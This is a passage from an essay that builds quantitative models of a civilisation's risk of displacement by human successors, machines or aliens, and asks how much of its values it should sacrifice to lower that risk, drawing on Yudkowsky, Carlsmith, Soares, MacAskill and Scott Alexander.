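| A rival exists within reach | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.4 to 7.6 per cent |
| Contact while resources remain | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 2.5 to 4.8 per cent |
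| Losing, given contact | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 to 18 per cent |
| Share then lost | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 to 7.2 per cent |
| **Resulting *r*** | **about 0.04 per cent** | **4 per cent** | **about 73 per cent** | |

The high result is about 1,900 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 19. Most of the gap comes from the estimates of whether rivals exist and whether they would win. Starting from the middle set, changing the probability of losing changes *r* the most, because at 0.2 that probability has the most room to rise. Knowing better when contact would happen would barely narrow the range.

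One low factor is enough to make *r* small, even if the other three are high. In the high set, reducing the probability that rivals exist to 0.05 lowers *r* from 73 per cent to about 4 per cent.

If the three sets are equally likely, the average risk is 26 per cent, even though two of them give 4 per cent or less. The high set supplies 95 per cent of that average. If it had only a 5 per cent chance of being right, it would still add 3.7 percentage points, almost as much as the middle set would add if it were certain. Sandberg and colleagues obtained an average of 53 million civilisations from published guesses, but the median was only 100, so high cases dominate that average too.

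*r* is by definition an average. A median would be more stable, but using it would mean ignoring the high cases, which account for most of the civilisation's expected loss. One extreme case can raise the average share only so far, because a share can't exceed 1, but the quantity of resources lost has no such limit. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with a single galaxy, of which the civilisation loses 80 per cent, and one with 100 galaxies, of which it loses 10 per cent. The average share lost is 45 per cent, but the civilisation loses only about 11 per cent of the galaxies it could expect to have.

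### Several classes of rival

The risks from different classes do not simply add up. Two classes that each carried a risk of 73 per cent would together take 146 per cent of a civilisation's resources, which is impossible. If the classes act independently, each takes its fraction of whatever the others have left, so the civilisation should multiply the fractions it expects to keep:

total *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × (1 − *r*₃)

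If the risks are 10 per cent from human successors, 20 per cent from machines and 30 per cent from aliens, the total risk is about 50 per cent, not the 60 per cent that adding them would give. The correction hardly matters for small risks. For example, two risks of 4 per cent combine to 7.8 per cent instead of 8.

The classes must not overlap. If a breakaway group builds the machines that displace everyone else, the loss belongs under human successors or under machines, but not both. The order of events also matters, because a civilisation that had lost half its galaxies to machines might be much weaker when aliens arrived. It would need to estimate the alien risk separately for that case. If the machines had already taken everything, a later alien conquest would take nothing more from the civilisation.

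### Where the inputs could come from

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of human extinction and similar catastrophes. They rated ten methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and each method scored low on at least one. Although displacement is a different subject, anyone estimating its probability has to choose among much the same methods.

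Comparison cases provide real frequencies, which can show that a theorist's expectations are wrong. They are most useful for human successors, though the rate depends heavily on which historical cases are chosen. Short records also miss rare events. In an example from Beard and colleagues, an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 per cent chance of striking Earth each year. About two times in three, a 100-year record would contain no strike, and an analyst who relied on it would underestimate the danger. One remedy is to count near misses, such as asteroids that passed close by. For values, near misses might include cultures that lost most of their land or speakers and later recovered.

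Decomposition, the method behind the four-factor formula, lets people use different evidence for each factor and see where they disagree, but it can't make them agree. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on altered influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Each is the probability of a laboratory infection multiplied by the probability of a failure to contain it. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate differs from Fouchier's by more than seven orders of magnitude, a far wider gap than the one between 0.04 and 73 per cent.

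Formal models calculate one quantity from assumptions about others. The grabby aliens model, for instance, uses assumptions about evolution and expansion speed to estimate when we would meet aliens. Such models can show which inputs matter, but the values of those inputs must come from elsewhere. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) models the value of spending $1 million now to make humanity's survival slightly more likely. The benefit lasts until a later event makes it irrelevant, such as an extinction or the arrival of another expanding civilisation. He calls the annual rate of such events both the most consequential input and the hardest to estimate. When he lowers it from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million, the estimated value rises by nearly 19 orders of magnitude. He therefore reports results for many rates and leaves readers to judge which are plausible.

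Expert judgement can give a probability for any event, including losing to aliens, where the other methods are of little use. Nearly half of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied on it at least in part. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty fairly accurately, but few of the experts who published estimates reported having had such training. Even "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, do significantly worse on events more than a year away, and nobody can check a forecast about the next billion years.

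Surveys of experts create another problem when the question has several parts, because the result can depend on whether the medians are taken before or after multiplying. Suppose three experts estimate the probability that rivals exist and the probability of losing to them if they exist. One answers 90 and 10 per cent, another 10 and 90, and the third 50 and 50. Multiplying the two median answers gives 25 per cent, but the experts' own products are 9, 9 and 25 per cent, with a median of 9. Beard and colleagues favour more structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts see one another's reasons anonymously and then revise their answers. This can correct careless answers, but it can't make up for knowledge that all the experts lack.

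A decomposed model may still be useful for comparing policies when its inputs are poor. *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions* extends a model in which machines built by different civilisations meet and bargain. Its inputs include the fraction of machines that hold a given set of values, the fraction willing to cooperate, and how often bargaining succeeds. The model compares the benefit of giving a machine the right values with the benefit of making it cooperative, whatever its values are. Both benefits are proportional to the share of all resources that the machine will control, so the comparison does not depend on that share. Similarly, a civilisation could compare two defences against aliens without knowing how likely aliens are to exist.

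*Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions* identifies the success of bargaining and the value of each outcome as the least well-founded parts of the basic model. In more complex versions, strong opinions about some inputs, such as how machines form their values, could drastically change the conclusions. But with a moderately wide spread of opinion, work on cooperation remained competitive with work on values.

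### No observed contact

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that data on past events cannot measure the probability of the most severe catastrophes, because none has ever happened. Contact with another civilisation has never happened either, so any estimate of the probability of losing to aliens depends almost entirely on what a person assumed before looking for evidence.

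People who claim to know nothing about the probability of losing can still start from very different assumptions. One person might treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5, while another might treat every order of magnitude from one in a million up to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of about 0.07. With the other three factors at their middle values, *r* is 10 per cent for the first person and 1.4 per cent for the second. No observation supports one assumption over the other.

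The first person's estimate would also change sharply after a single contact. Under the usual rule for updating such an assumption, one defeat would raise the average probability of losing from a half to two-thirds, and one successful defence would lower it to a third. The lack of cases is no reason to raise or lower *r*, but it makes the estimate unstable.

### Factors that move together

Multiplying the average value of each factor gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently, and they probably don't. A rival with better technology would expand faster, which makes contact more likely, and would also be more likely to win and to take more afterwards.

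Suppose, for example, that a rival certainly exists and is equally likely to be advanced or backward. The other three factors are each 0.9 if it is advanced and 0.1 if it is backward. Each factor averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives an *r* of 12.5 per cent. The correct figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5 per cent, nearly three times as much.

Factors can also be negatively correlated. If there are many rivals, contact is more likely, but each may have little territory and strength. Multiplying the factors' averages would then give too high a value for *r*.

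This also affects how likely the extreme sets of inputs are. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying ranges can overstate uncertainty, because several extreme values seldom occur together. If each factor independently had a one in ten chance of being as high as in the high set, the chance of all four being that high would be one in 10,000. If better technology raised all of them at once, the chance could be close to one in ten.

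A Bayesian network can represent such links in a diagram where each variable has a table showing how its probability depends on the variables that influence it. Beard and colleagues rate these networks highly for handling uncertainty, but when there is little evidence, the results depend heavily on the assumptions of whoever fills in the tables.

### Small annual risks over billions of years

A civilisation that avoids displacement this century could still be displaced in a later one. The simplest model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that if the civilisation has not yet been displaced, its chance of displacement is the same each year. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this model to AI agents' failures at long tasks, but the mathematics is the same for any kind of failure. With an annual hazard *h*, the chance that a civilisation still holds its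 resources after *t* years is exp(−*ht*). A civilisation with an even chance of avoiding displacement for a billion years therefore has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding it for about 320 million years.

The hazard might instead fall as a civilisation ages. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* examines a rule proposed by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, under which the annual hazard is 1 divided by age in years. Under this rule, the journal *Nature*, when it was 123 years old, had a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 123 years and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 1,107. If the hazard falls with age but also depends on a fixed time scale, the chance of lasting another 1,107 years can drop to about 0.2 per cent.

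The table compares three civilisations that each face a hazard of one in ten million this year. For the first, the hazard never changes. The second is 10 million years old and follows Gott's rule. For the third, the hazard halves every million years. In all three cases, displacement is total and permanent if it happens.

| Chance of still holding its resources after | Constant hazard | Hazard of 1/age | Hazard that halves every million years |
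|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 90 per cent | 91 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 10 million years | 37 per cent | 50 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 100 million years | 0.005 per cent | 9 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 1 billion years | practically zero | 1 per cent | 87 per cent |
| ***r* if it uses its resources evenly over a billion years** | **99 per cent** | **95 per cent** | **13 per cent** |

An observer could not tell these civilisations apart at the start from any realistic record, because each has about a 99.99 per cent chance of avoiding displacement over the first thousand years. Yet their values of *r* range from 13 to 99 per cent. Patience makes the difference larger. For example, if the second civilisation saved everything for the end of the billion years, its *r* would rise from 95 to 99 per cent.

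A falling hazard is therefore reassuring only if it falls fast enough. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies a related rule to signals from alien technology: their expected remaining lifetime grows in proportion to their age. That lifetime is finite only if the hazard is always greater than 1/age. A civilisation that followed this rule and faced the same hazard this year would do even worse than the second one in the table, even though it became safer every year.

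Tarsney considers several reasons the hazard rate might fall over time. A civilisation that has survived for a long time probably faces no severe threat, and one spread across many stars can survive local disasters. But he keeps the rate constant in his basic model, partly for simplicity and partly because he doubts these reasons. Settling other stars protects against asteroids but does little against hostile machines, and most of the dangers that worry people now were unimaginable a century ago. He thinks replacements for human civilisation appear at a rate of no more than one in a million per year. At that upper limit, one would almost certainly appear within 10 billion years. He also sees no clear reason to rule out a total rate as low as one in 10<sup>20</sup> per year, at which the danger would be negligible.

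Being unsure about a constant hazard has much the same effect as expecting it to fall. If the annual hazard is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion, the chance of lasting a billion years is about 18 per cent, almost all of it from the lower hazard. Using the average of the two hazards would put the chance at practically zero. A civilisation that survived that long would know that its hazard was almost certainly the lower one.

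The hazard from aliens should eventually disappear, because cosmic expansion will prevent new arrivals from reaching the civilisation, but rivals from within could keep appearing for as long as its members can change.

### Rivals selected by expansion

The rivals a civilisation meets are unlikely to be typical of all civilisations. Most civilisations may never expand, and those that spread furthest are the most likely to reach another's territory.

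Suppose that 1 per cent of civilisations expand aggressively, each covering 1,000 times as much space as an ordinary one, and that the chance of meeting each type is proportional to the space it covers. About 91 per cent of encounters would then be with aggressive expanders. If the probability of losing is 0.8 against them and 0.1 against the others, the average probability is 0.11 over all civilisations but 0.74 over those one would meet. Using the first figure would underestimate *r* by a factor of about seven.

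The opposite mistake is to use 0.8 because only aggressive expanders matter, but then include other civilisations when estimating whether a rival exists. Selection for speed also need not favour strength in war. In Hanson's model, colonists at the frontier take nearly all their working capital with them, so such an expander might be strong at its edge and weak everywhere else.

### Whose values count as the same

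Two people who agreed about every future event could still calculate very different values of *r*. For example, both might expect competition to eventually leave 60 per cent of a civilisation's resources with descendants who love music and knowledge but have no families, 30 per cent with machines that share only the civilisation's curiosity, and 10 per cent with aliens that share none of its values.

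The estimate of *r* is 100 per cent for someone who insists on the complete set of values, 40 per cent for someone who accepts the descendants but not the machines, and 10 per cent for someone who counts only the aliens as having different values. Giving partial credit seems a sensible compromise, although it measures lost value instead of lost resources, and the weights are moral judgements that others could reject. For example, if the descendants' resources count for 70 per cent of their full worth, the machines' for 20 per cent and the aliens' for nothing, the loss is 52 per cent.

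It is also unclear how often a civilisation's values would arise elsewhere by chance. *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions* assumes that machines that fail to adopt their makers' values will happen to hold a particular set of values as often as that set occurs among all the machines in the universe. It notes that the figure should be much lower, perhaps zero, if such values arise through evolution but almost never through the training of machines. With a lower figure, more machines would count as rivals, which would raise *r*.

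### Estimates that change the risk

Beard and colleagues note that assessing a risk can change it, because people who take a threat seriously may do more to prevent it. For most of their review, they assume that people will keep reducing each risk about as much as they do now. They suspect this assumption makes the danger look greater than it is.

If a civilisation reacts to its own estimates of the risk, an estimate is accurate only if it matches the risk that remains after the reaction. Suppose that the risk is 40 per cent if nobody worries about it, and that each percentage point in the published estimate leads to defences that remove half a point of risk. Publishing an estimate of 40 per cent then reduces the risk to 20 per cent. If experts lower the estimate to 20 per cent, people relax and the risk rises to 30 per cent. After several more revisions, the estimate and the risk both settle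 at about 27 per cent.

If people reacted more strongly to the published estimates, the estimates might never settle. If the risk started at 40 per cent and each percentage point in the published estimate lowered it by 1.5 points, an estimate of 40 per cent would eliminate the risk, an estimate of zero would restore it to 40 per cent, and the cycle would repeat. An estimate of 16 per cent would prove correct, but the experts would not reach it by revising the figure each time. An alarming estimate could also increase the danger, for instance by starting an arms race among groups that had been at peace.

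Climate researchers avoid part of this problem by making separate estimates for different paths of future emissions. A civilisation could likewise calculate a separate *r* for each policy it might adopt, though it would then have to judge how long its successors would keep to that policy.

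## When giving up some values now would be worth it

Once a civilisation has estimated its displacement risk under each available policy, it can ask how much it should sacrifice for a safer one. This depends partly on how bad it would be to lose. It should give up little to stop rivals who would fill the galaxies with art and friendship, even if they are almost certain to win, but much more to stop rivals who would fill the galaxies with paper clips.

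Let *w* be the value of what a rival does with a resource, as a fraction of the value the civilisation would have achieved with it, both judged by the civilisation's original values. A *w* of 1 means it makes no difference who owns the resource, 0 means the rival's use is no better than leaving it untouched, and a negative *w* means the rival's use is worse, for example because it causes suffering.

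### What a rival's future would be worth

Yudkowsky gives the best-known argument that *w* is close to zero. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whoever shapes it inherits human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise those morals. He would welcome a strange future, even a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he could never understand, but he thinks a future without this inheritance would be dull.

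Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a mind that has every human value except one. Without boredom, it might replay its best experience forever. If it valued feelings but not what the feelings are about, it might enjoy the sense of having helped a friend without ever helping anyone. If it valued everything except conscious experience, it might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

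These examples show a near-zero *w* only if the ingredients of a good future multiply together. Suppose four things matter equally (consciousness, happiness, variety and knowledge), and a rival scores full marks on three but zero on variety. Its future is worth 75 per cent of the best one if the scores add, but nothing if they multiply. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) includes the idea of value as a product of factors when discussing why an ideal future is fragile. With ten such factors, a rival that achieved 80 per cent on each would produce only about 11 per cent of the possible value. Some values probably work this way, since happiness needs someone conscious to feel it. Others seem more independent; music, for example, would surely be worth something in a world without mathematics.

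Some readers objected that competition would preserve boredom, because an agent that never tries anything new can't do science or build spaceships. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection. He expects most minds to explore only as much as is useful and then repeat the best thing they have found. A gold-mining machine might keep searching for new places to dig without getting bored of gold. But if competition never ended, useful exploration might never end either, and the machine's world could contain a great deal of invention for a dull purpose.

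Carlsmith considers what might survive in a world of power-maximisers. He thinks consciousness might, if any intelligent agent that can model itself is conscious, though nobody knows whether that is so. He is less hopeful about pleasure. Some people find beauty wherever form fits function, as in a gazelle, but he does not find missiles beautiful. Equals might benefit from cooperating, but the weak could expect little kindness. Power-maximisers might also keep adopting new strategies, which would make their world more varied than one covered in paper clips. He suggests that people might feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature today, which some dislike. He still thinks the chance of a very bad outcome is too high to allow unrestrained competition.

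A questioner doubted that such a world would need much intelligence, since a clever machine might release a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith replied that a blight would eventually meet rivals or unfamiliar problems, and would need intelligence to survive. His hope for consciousness therefore depends on the competition continuing, since a power-maximiser that had beaten everyone else would have less use for other minds.

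Few people have put a number on *w*. One writer, who thinks competition may go on shaping values indefinitely, guesses that a future run by unknown machine successors would be worth 10 per cent of one that humans control. The writer expects competition to eliminate machines fanatically devoted to a single goal, leaving successors more like an alien species. People could raise the figure by building machines whose flourishing they would consider good. The 10 per cent isn't based on a calculation, but it shows that someone can reject Yudkowsky's extreme view and still expect most of the value to be lost if humans lose control.

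Soares rates futures run by aliens on a scale from utopia to dystopia. He expects most to be "pretty good" or "meh". A "pretty good" future is at least as good as filling the same region with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022, and a "meh" future is less good than that but no worse than an empty universe. He gives almost no probability to the worst outcome physically possible. But he suspects that alien control would lose orders of magnitude of value compared with control by humans who never built superintelligence. If that means a factor of at least a hundred, *w* for aliens is 1 per cent or less. These views are consistent because he thinks the best futures would be vastly better than any number of lives like today's.

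One reason for his low estimate is that he puts the odds at two or three to one against sentience being common among advanced alien species. He expects misaligned AI to do even worse than aliens, because aliens, like humans, would have evolved. But he would rather meet aliens than be alone, even though humanity would then hold fewer galaxies, because he values the contact itself. *w* may therefore vary between resources. A civilisation might gain from a neighbour that held some galaxies, but lose a great deal if that neighbour took nearly all of them.

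*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* describes a much more favourable possibility, the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, under which aliens would produce about as much value from the same resources as humanity's descendants would. One reason to believe it is that few kinds of species may be able to spread through space, so those that do may be alike. Another is that the far future is so hard to predict that nobody may be able to tell which species would use its resources better.

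The essay collects arguments on both sides without endorsing them. Simon Knutsson suggests that a species must learn to cooperate before it can colonise space, which might make successful colonists fairly peaceful. Tomasik replies that a species could also keep the peace through dictatorship, or through loyalty to its own group that excludes outsiders. He expects a randomly chosen species to be less compassionate than humans, because humans value compassion unusually highly and other species probably value something else. Bonobos might have done better in humanity's place, but chimpanzees or killer whales might have done much worse. Anthony DiGiovanni points out that humans have committed genocides, rapidly expanded factory farming, and shown more planned aggression than other primates.

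Ignorance about aliens is a poor reason to set *w* at 1, because the person judging is human. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom the essay also quotes, argue that what people would want after careful reflection probably depends on human culture and the human brain. Human descendants are therefore more likely than aliens to want similar things. This advantage weakens as the descendants change and might be small after a million years of redesign.

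*w* also differs between rivals. The large religious families that Hanson expects to inherit the Earth already care about friendship and honesty, so someone who dislikes their way of life might still set their *w* at 0.8. The rivals that are hardest to beat may have the lowest *w*, because they have given up everything that slows them down. A decision should therefore use the average *w* of the rivals a civilisation would lose to, weighted by how much each would take. Anyone who has already given rivals partial credit when estimating *r* should set *w* at zero to avoid counting that credit twice.

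### How large a sacrifice a lower risk justifies

Let the worth of all the civilisation's future resources, used according to its present values, be 1. If it keeps those values, it can expect to hold a share 1 − *r* at full worth, while rivals hold a share *r* that is worth only *w*. The total is

(1 − *r*) + *rw*

Now suppose the civilisation gives up a fraction *g* of what it values, and this lowers the risk to *r*′. It keeps a larger share, but each resource is worth only 1 − *g* by its original values. The total becomes

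(1 − *r*′)(1 − *g*) + *r*′*w*

The second total is larger than the first only when

*g* < (*r* − *r*′)(1 − *w*) / (1 − *r*′)

The difference *r* − *r*′ is the avoidable risk, and 1 − *w* measures how much value is lost when a competitor takes a resource. The formula divides by 1 − *r*′ because the sacrifice reduces the value of only the resources that the civilisation keeps.

One way to measure *g* is to ask how many resources a person would trade for the value. If someone considers a future without music exactly as good as a future with music and 3 per cent fewer galaxies, then giving up music has a *g* of 3 per cent. For someone who thinks that nothing matters without consciousness, giving up consciousness has a *g* of 100 per cent. No reduction in risk can justify that unless *w* is negative, because otherwise the right-hand side of the formula can't exceed 1.

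The table applies the formula to the low, middle and high estimates of *r* from the earlier invented inputs, assuming that the sacrifice halves the risk.

| Risk without the sacrifice | Largest justified *g* if *w* is 0 | If *w* is 0.1 | If *w* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 per cent | 0.02 per cent | 0.018 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 2 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 73 per cent | 58 per cent | 52 per cent | 29 per cent |

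Replacing Yudkowsky's view with the guess of 10 per cent barely changes the answer. Raising *w* to 0.5 halves every figure, and raising it to 1 reduces them all to zero. A *w* of −0.5, for a rival that causes suffering, would increase the middle figure from 2 to about 3 per cent. Disagreement about *r* matters far more. Giving up a tenth of all that a civilisation values, for example, would be well worth it if the highest estimate is right, but far too much if the lowest is.

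It is also optimistic to assume that a sacrifice would halve the risk, especially when *r* is high because the rivals are older and larger. If the sacrifice lowered a risk of 73 per cent only to 71 per cent, the largest justified *g* would fall from 58 to about 7 per cent. The same two-point reduction would justify only 2 per cent if the risk started at 4 per cent. The difference arises because a civilisation that expects to keep only 29 per cent of its resources has fewer resources whose value the sacrifice would reduce.

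The reduction in risk is uncertain. Suppose a reform has only a one in four chance of halving a 4 per cent risk and otherwise does nothing. On average it lowers the risk to 3.5 per cent, which justifies a *g* of about 0.5 per cent. Hanson's remedies for declining cultures and Tyler's proposal to free machines from a duty to humans are both untested, so their expected benefits need a similar discount.

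### A certain loss now and a possible loss later

The formula counts the sacrifice only in futures where the civilisation keeps its resources. In practice, people would start making it now and would bear it whether or not a rival ever arrived. Subtracting the present generation's loss from the benefit corrects for this, but that loss is a tiny part of the total if the civilisation might last for billions of years.

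Suppose the next century holds a millionth of all the value the civilisation could ever achieve. If *w* is 0, a policy that made the century worthless would then be justified if it lowered *r* by more than one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Few people would accept this, and nobody can measure *r* precisely enough to know whether a policy had such an effect. Someone who thinks that people alive today have special claims on one another should set a limit on what the present generation has to give up that does not depend on how much value the future could hold.

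People who would rather accept a certain loss of 2 per cent than a 2 per cent chance of losing everything could, however, reasonably give up somewhat more than the table allows if displacement would be total. This would not be reasonable if displacement would take only a few border colonies, since a civilisation can absorb that loss.

### Waiting for evidence

A civilisation does not have to make a final decision today. Suppose the three estimates of *r* are equally likely, *w* is 0, and a reform would halve the risk at a *g* of 10 per cent. The average risk is about 26 per cent, which justifies a *g* of up to 15 per cent, so the reform passes the test even though it would be a mistake under two of the three estimates.

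The civilisation can expect 74 per cent of the possible value if it never reforms and 78 per cent if it reforms now. If it could first find out which estimate was right, and reform only if the risk was high, it could expect 84 per cent. Waiting for the evidence is better than reforming now as long as the chance of it arriving too late for reform to help is below about 59 per cent.

Whether a civilisation would get enough warning depends on the rival. Earth might see fast-spreading aliens millions of years before they arrived. That should be long enough for most reforms, but distant colonists could not wait for Earth to decide.

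A small gap in growth is harder to detect in time because luck can hide it. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.3 points a year became detectable after about 44 years, when a slower group that started with half of the wealth would still hold about 47 per cent. Detecting a gap of 0.03 points took about 4,400 years, by which time the group's share would have fallen to about 21 per cent. Waiting for proof is therefore most dangerous when the disadvantage is small. The group could still stop the decline once it noticed, but it could regain its lost share only by growing faster than its rival.

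A reversible reform avoids much of this difficulty. In the example above, the civilisation could adopt the reform at once and cancel it if the risk turned out to be low or moderate. It would then do nearly as well as if it had waited, losing only what it gave up in the meantime. If the risk turned out to be high, the reform would already be in place. Changes of practice are often reversible, as when a state that pays parents to have more children stops paying them.

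Changes of value are harder to undo. A civilisation could record all its music, and Shulman's error-correcting machines could preserve the recordings for eons, but the recordings would not make anyone want to listen again. Descendants would have to want the old value back, and people who have lost a value usually have no reason to. A permanent sacrifice should therefore have to bring a larger benefit than a temporary one, because it also removes the chance to correct a mistake. Delay can cause permanent losses too, since galaxies that a rival has burned or fortified may be impossible to recover. The choice is then between two irreversible losses, and the formula is useful only if someone has estimated both.

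### Small concessions that add up

A civilisation that changes its values will make its next decision with the new values. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with a story in which Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity. He is then offered the same deal again.

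Gandhi might decide in advance to stop after five pills, because he trusts himself to remain a pacifist with 95 per cent of his original reluctance to kill. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares slightly less about pacifism than the original did, and sees no great harm in falling to 90 per cent. If every version of Gandhi accepts a successor 5 per cent more murderous than himself, he eventually becomes a killer without any version having chosen that outcome.

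The threshold formula can lead a civilisation down the same path. Suppose it meets a series of rivals, each with a 10 per cent chance of taking everything. Each time, it can halve that risk by giving up 3 per cent of the values it still has. A rival's use of resources is worth 0.3 by the original values. At the first offer, the largest justified *g* is about 3.7 per cent, so the civilisation accepts.

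As the civilisation gives up more of its values, its own use of resources becomes worth less by the original values, so it has less reason to keep those resources from a rival. If *v* is what its own use is then worth, the formula must use *w*/*v* in place of *w*. After 12 concessions, *v* has fallen to 0.69 and the largest justified *g* is just under 3 per cent, so the civilisation should refuse the next offer.

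A civilisation that judged each offer by its current values would never reach this point. It would always value its own use of resources at 1, so if it kept rating its rivals at 0.3, the thirteenth offer would look the same as the first. After 40 concessions, *v* would be below 0.3, and its founders would rather have lost to a rival at the start than have won with these descendants.

Alexander's remedy is to set a limit in advance and attach a penalty to crossing it. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The limit works best if it is a Schelling point, one that stands out enough for everyone to treat it as the dividing line. For a civilisation, "our successors must be conscious" would probably hold better than a rule against giving up more than 31 per cent of its values, since each generation could argue about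 the percentage. But a limit that successors can't move could also prevent a justified change, for example if they learned that the founders had been wrong or if a much more dangerous rival appeared.

Some concessions do damage by removing the power to refuse later ones. Alexander's example is a people that lets its government monitor every conversation and public place. If the military then staged a coup, nobody could organise resistance in secret. Similarly, a civilisation that gave up open debate to become more efficient might lose its main way of noticing that it had conceded too much. The *g* of such a concession should include the later losses it is likely to cause, even if the civilisation values debate only as a means.

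Concessions can also break up the coalition that defends the remaining values. Alexander imagines a country where 49 per cent of people are atheists who hate religion, and 51 small religions each have 1 per cent. If the religions stand together, they have a majority. If they let the government ban three of them, the remaining 48 can no longer outvote the atheists. A civilisation whose members care about different things faces a similar danger. If its musicians agree to abolish philosophy to save resources, they may later have too few allies to protect music.

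### Whose values should judge the change

The formula measures every loss by the civilisation's original values. By that standard, giving up a distinctive value is always a loss, and only a lower risk can make up for it. The people who live after the change will usually approve of it, because they judge it by the values it gave them. Both verdicts are predictable without examining the change, so neither is much evidence that it was good or bad.

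Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that people can only tell an improvement from a mere change by using a criterion already in their own brains, so they have no neutral standard. Even the wish to be open to strange new values is a human value, which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips would not share.

People need not keep every value they now hold. A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?* points out that evolution gave people conflicting values. For example, many people are most strongly motivated when they have an enemy to fear and hate, yet would prefer to be rid of that tendency. Soares similarly argues that to call present values flawed must be to say that they fall short of some other standard people hold. A society that ended slavery could justify the change by its existing concern for other people. One possible test of a change is therefore whether people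 who have not yet made it would approve if they understood its consequences and had time to think. Gandhi's first pills might pass this test, but the pill that turned him into a murderer would not.

Present values may also contain serious mistakes that nobody has noticed. MacAskill includes ongoing moral catastrophes among the reasons an ideal future is hard to reach, and factory farming is an obvious candidate. A civilisation would lose nothing by giving up a mistaken value. Suppose a reform would halve a 4 per cent risk but has a *g* of 3 per cent, above the limit of about 2 per cent. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the value given up is a mistake, the expected *g* falls to 1.8 per cent, which is below the limit, so the reform is worth it.

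But anyone who doubts their own values should also be less sure that their rivals' values are worse. If the same doubt raised *w* from 0 to 0.2, the limit would fall to about 1.6 per cent and the reform would fail again. Moral uncertainty reduces the expected loss from both change and defeat, so it is not enough on its own to determine whether a civilisation should adapt.

Carlsmith starts from the idea that power and goodness are different things, even if they sometimes occur together. On this view, seeing which values win does not settle whether giving up others would be worth it. The priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin came close to thinking that it does, and Carlsmith rejects the assumption that power and goodness go together. As Carlsmith describes him, Teilhard saw evolution as a movement towards God, and was confident that no asteroid would kill humanity because God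 wanted the movement to reach its goal.

A value's victory is evidence that it is right only if right values are more likely to win than wrong ones. Suppose someone thinks a value is equally likely to be right or wrong, and believes that right values win 60 per cent of their contests and wrong ones 50 per cent. Learning that the value won should raise their confidence that it is right from 50 per cent to only about 55 per cent. If birth rates or weapons decided the contest, right and wrong values may have been equally likely to win, in which case the result should not change their confidence. For example, the fact that farming societies that kept slaves displaced many that did not is not evidence that slavery is right.

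A society's success may be better evidence for its values when the same habit contributes to both. A society that lets people criticise it might invent more and also notice more of its own wrongs, so its success would be some evidence for its values. The reason to trust those values would still be the criticism they had survived, which someone could examine without knowing who had won. If a value is losing, that already raises *r*. Also lowering *g*, on the grounds that losing suggests the value is mistaken, would count the same fact twice.
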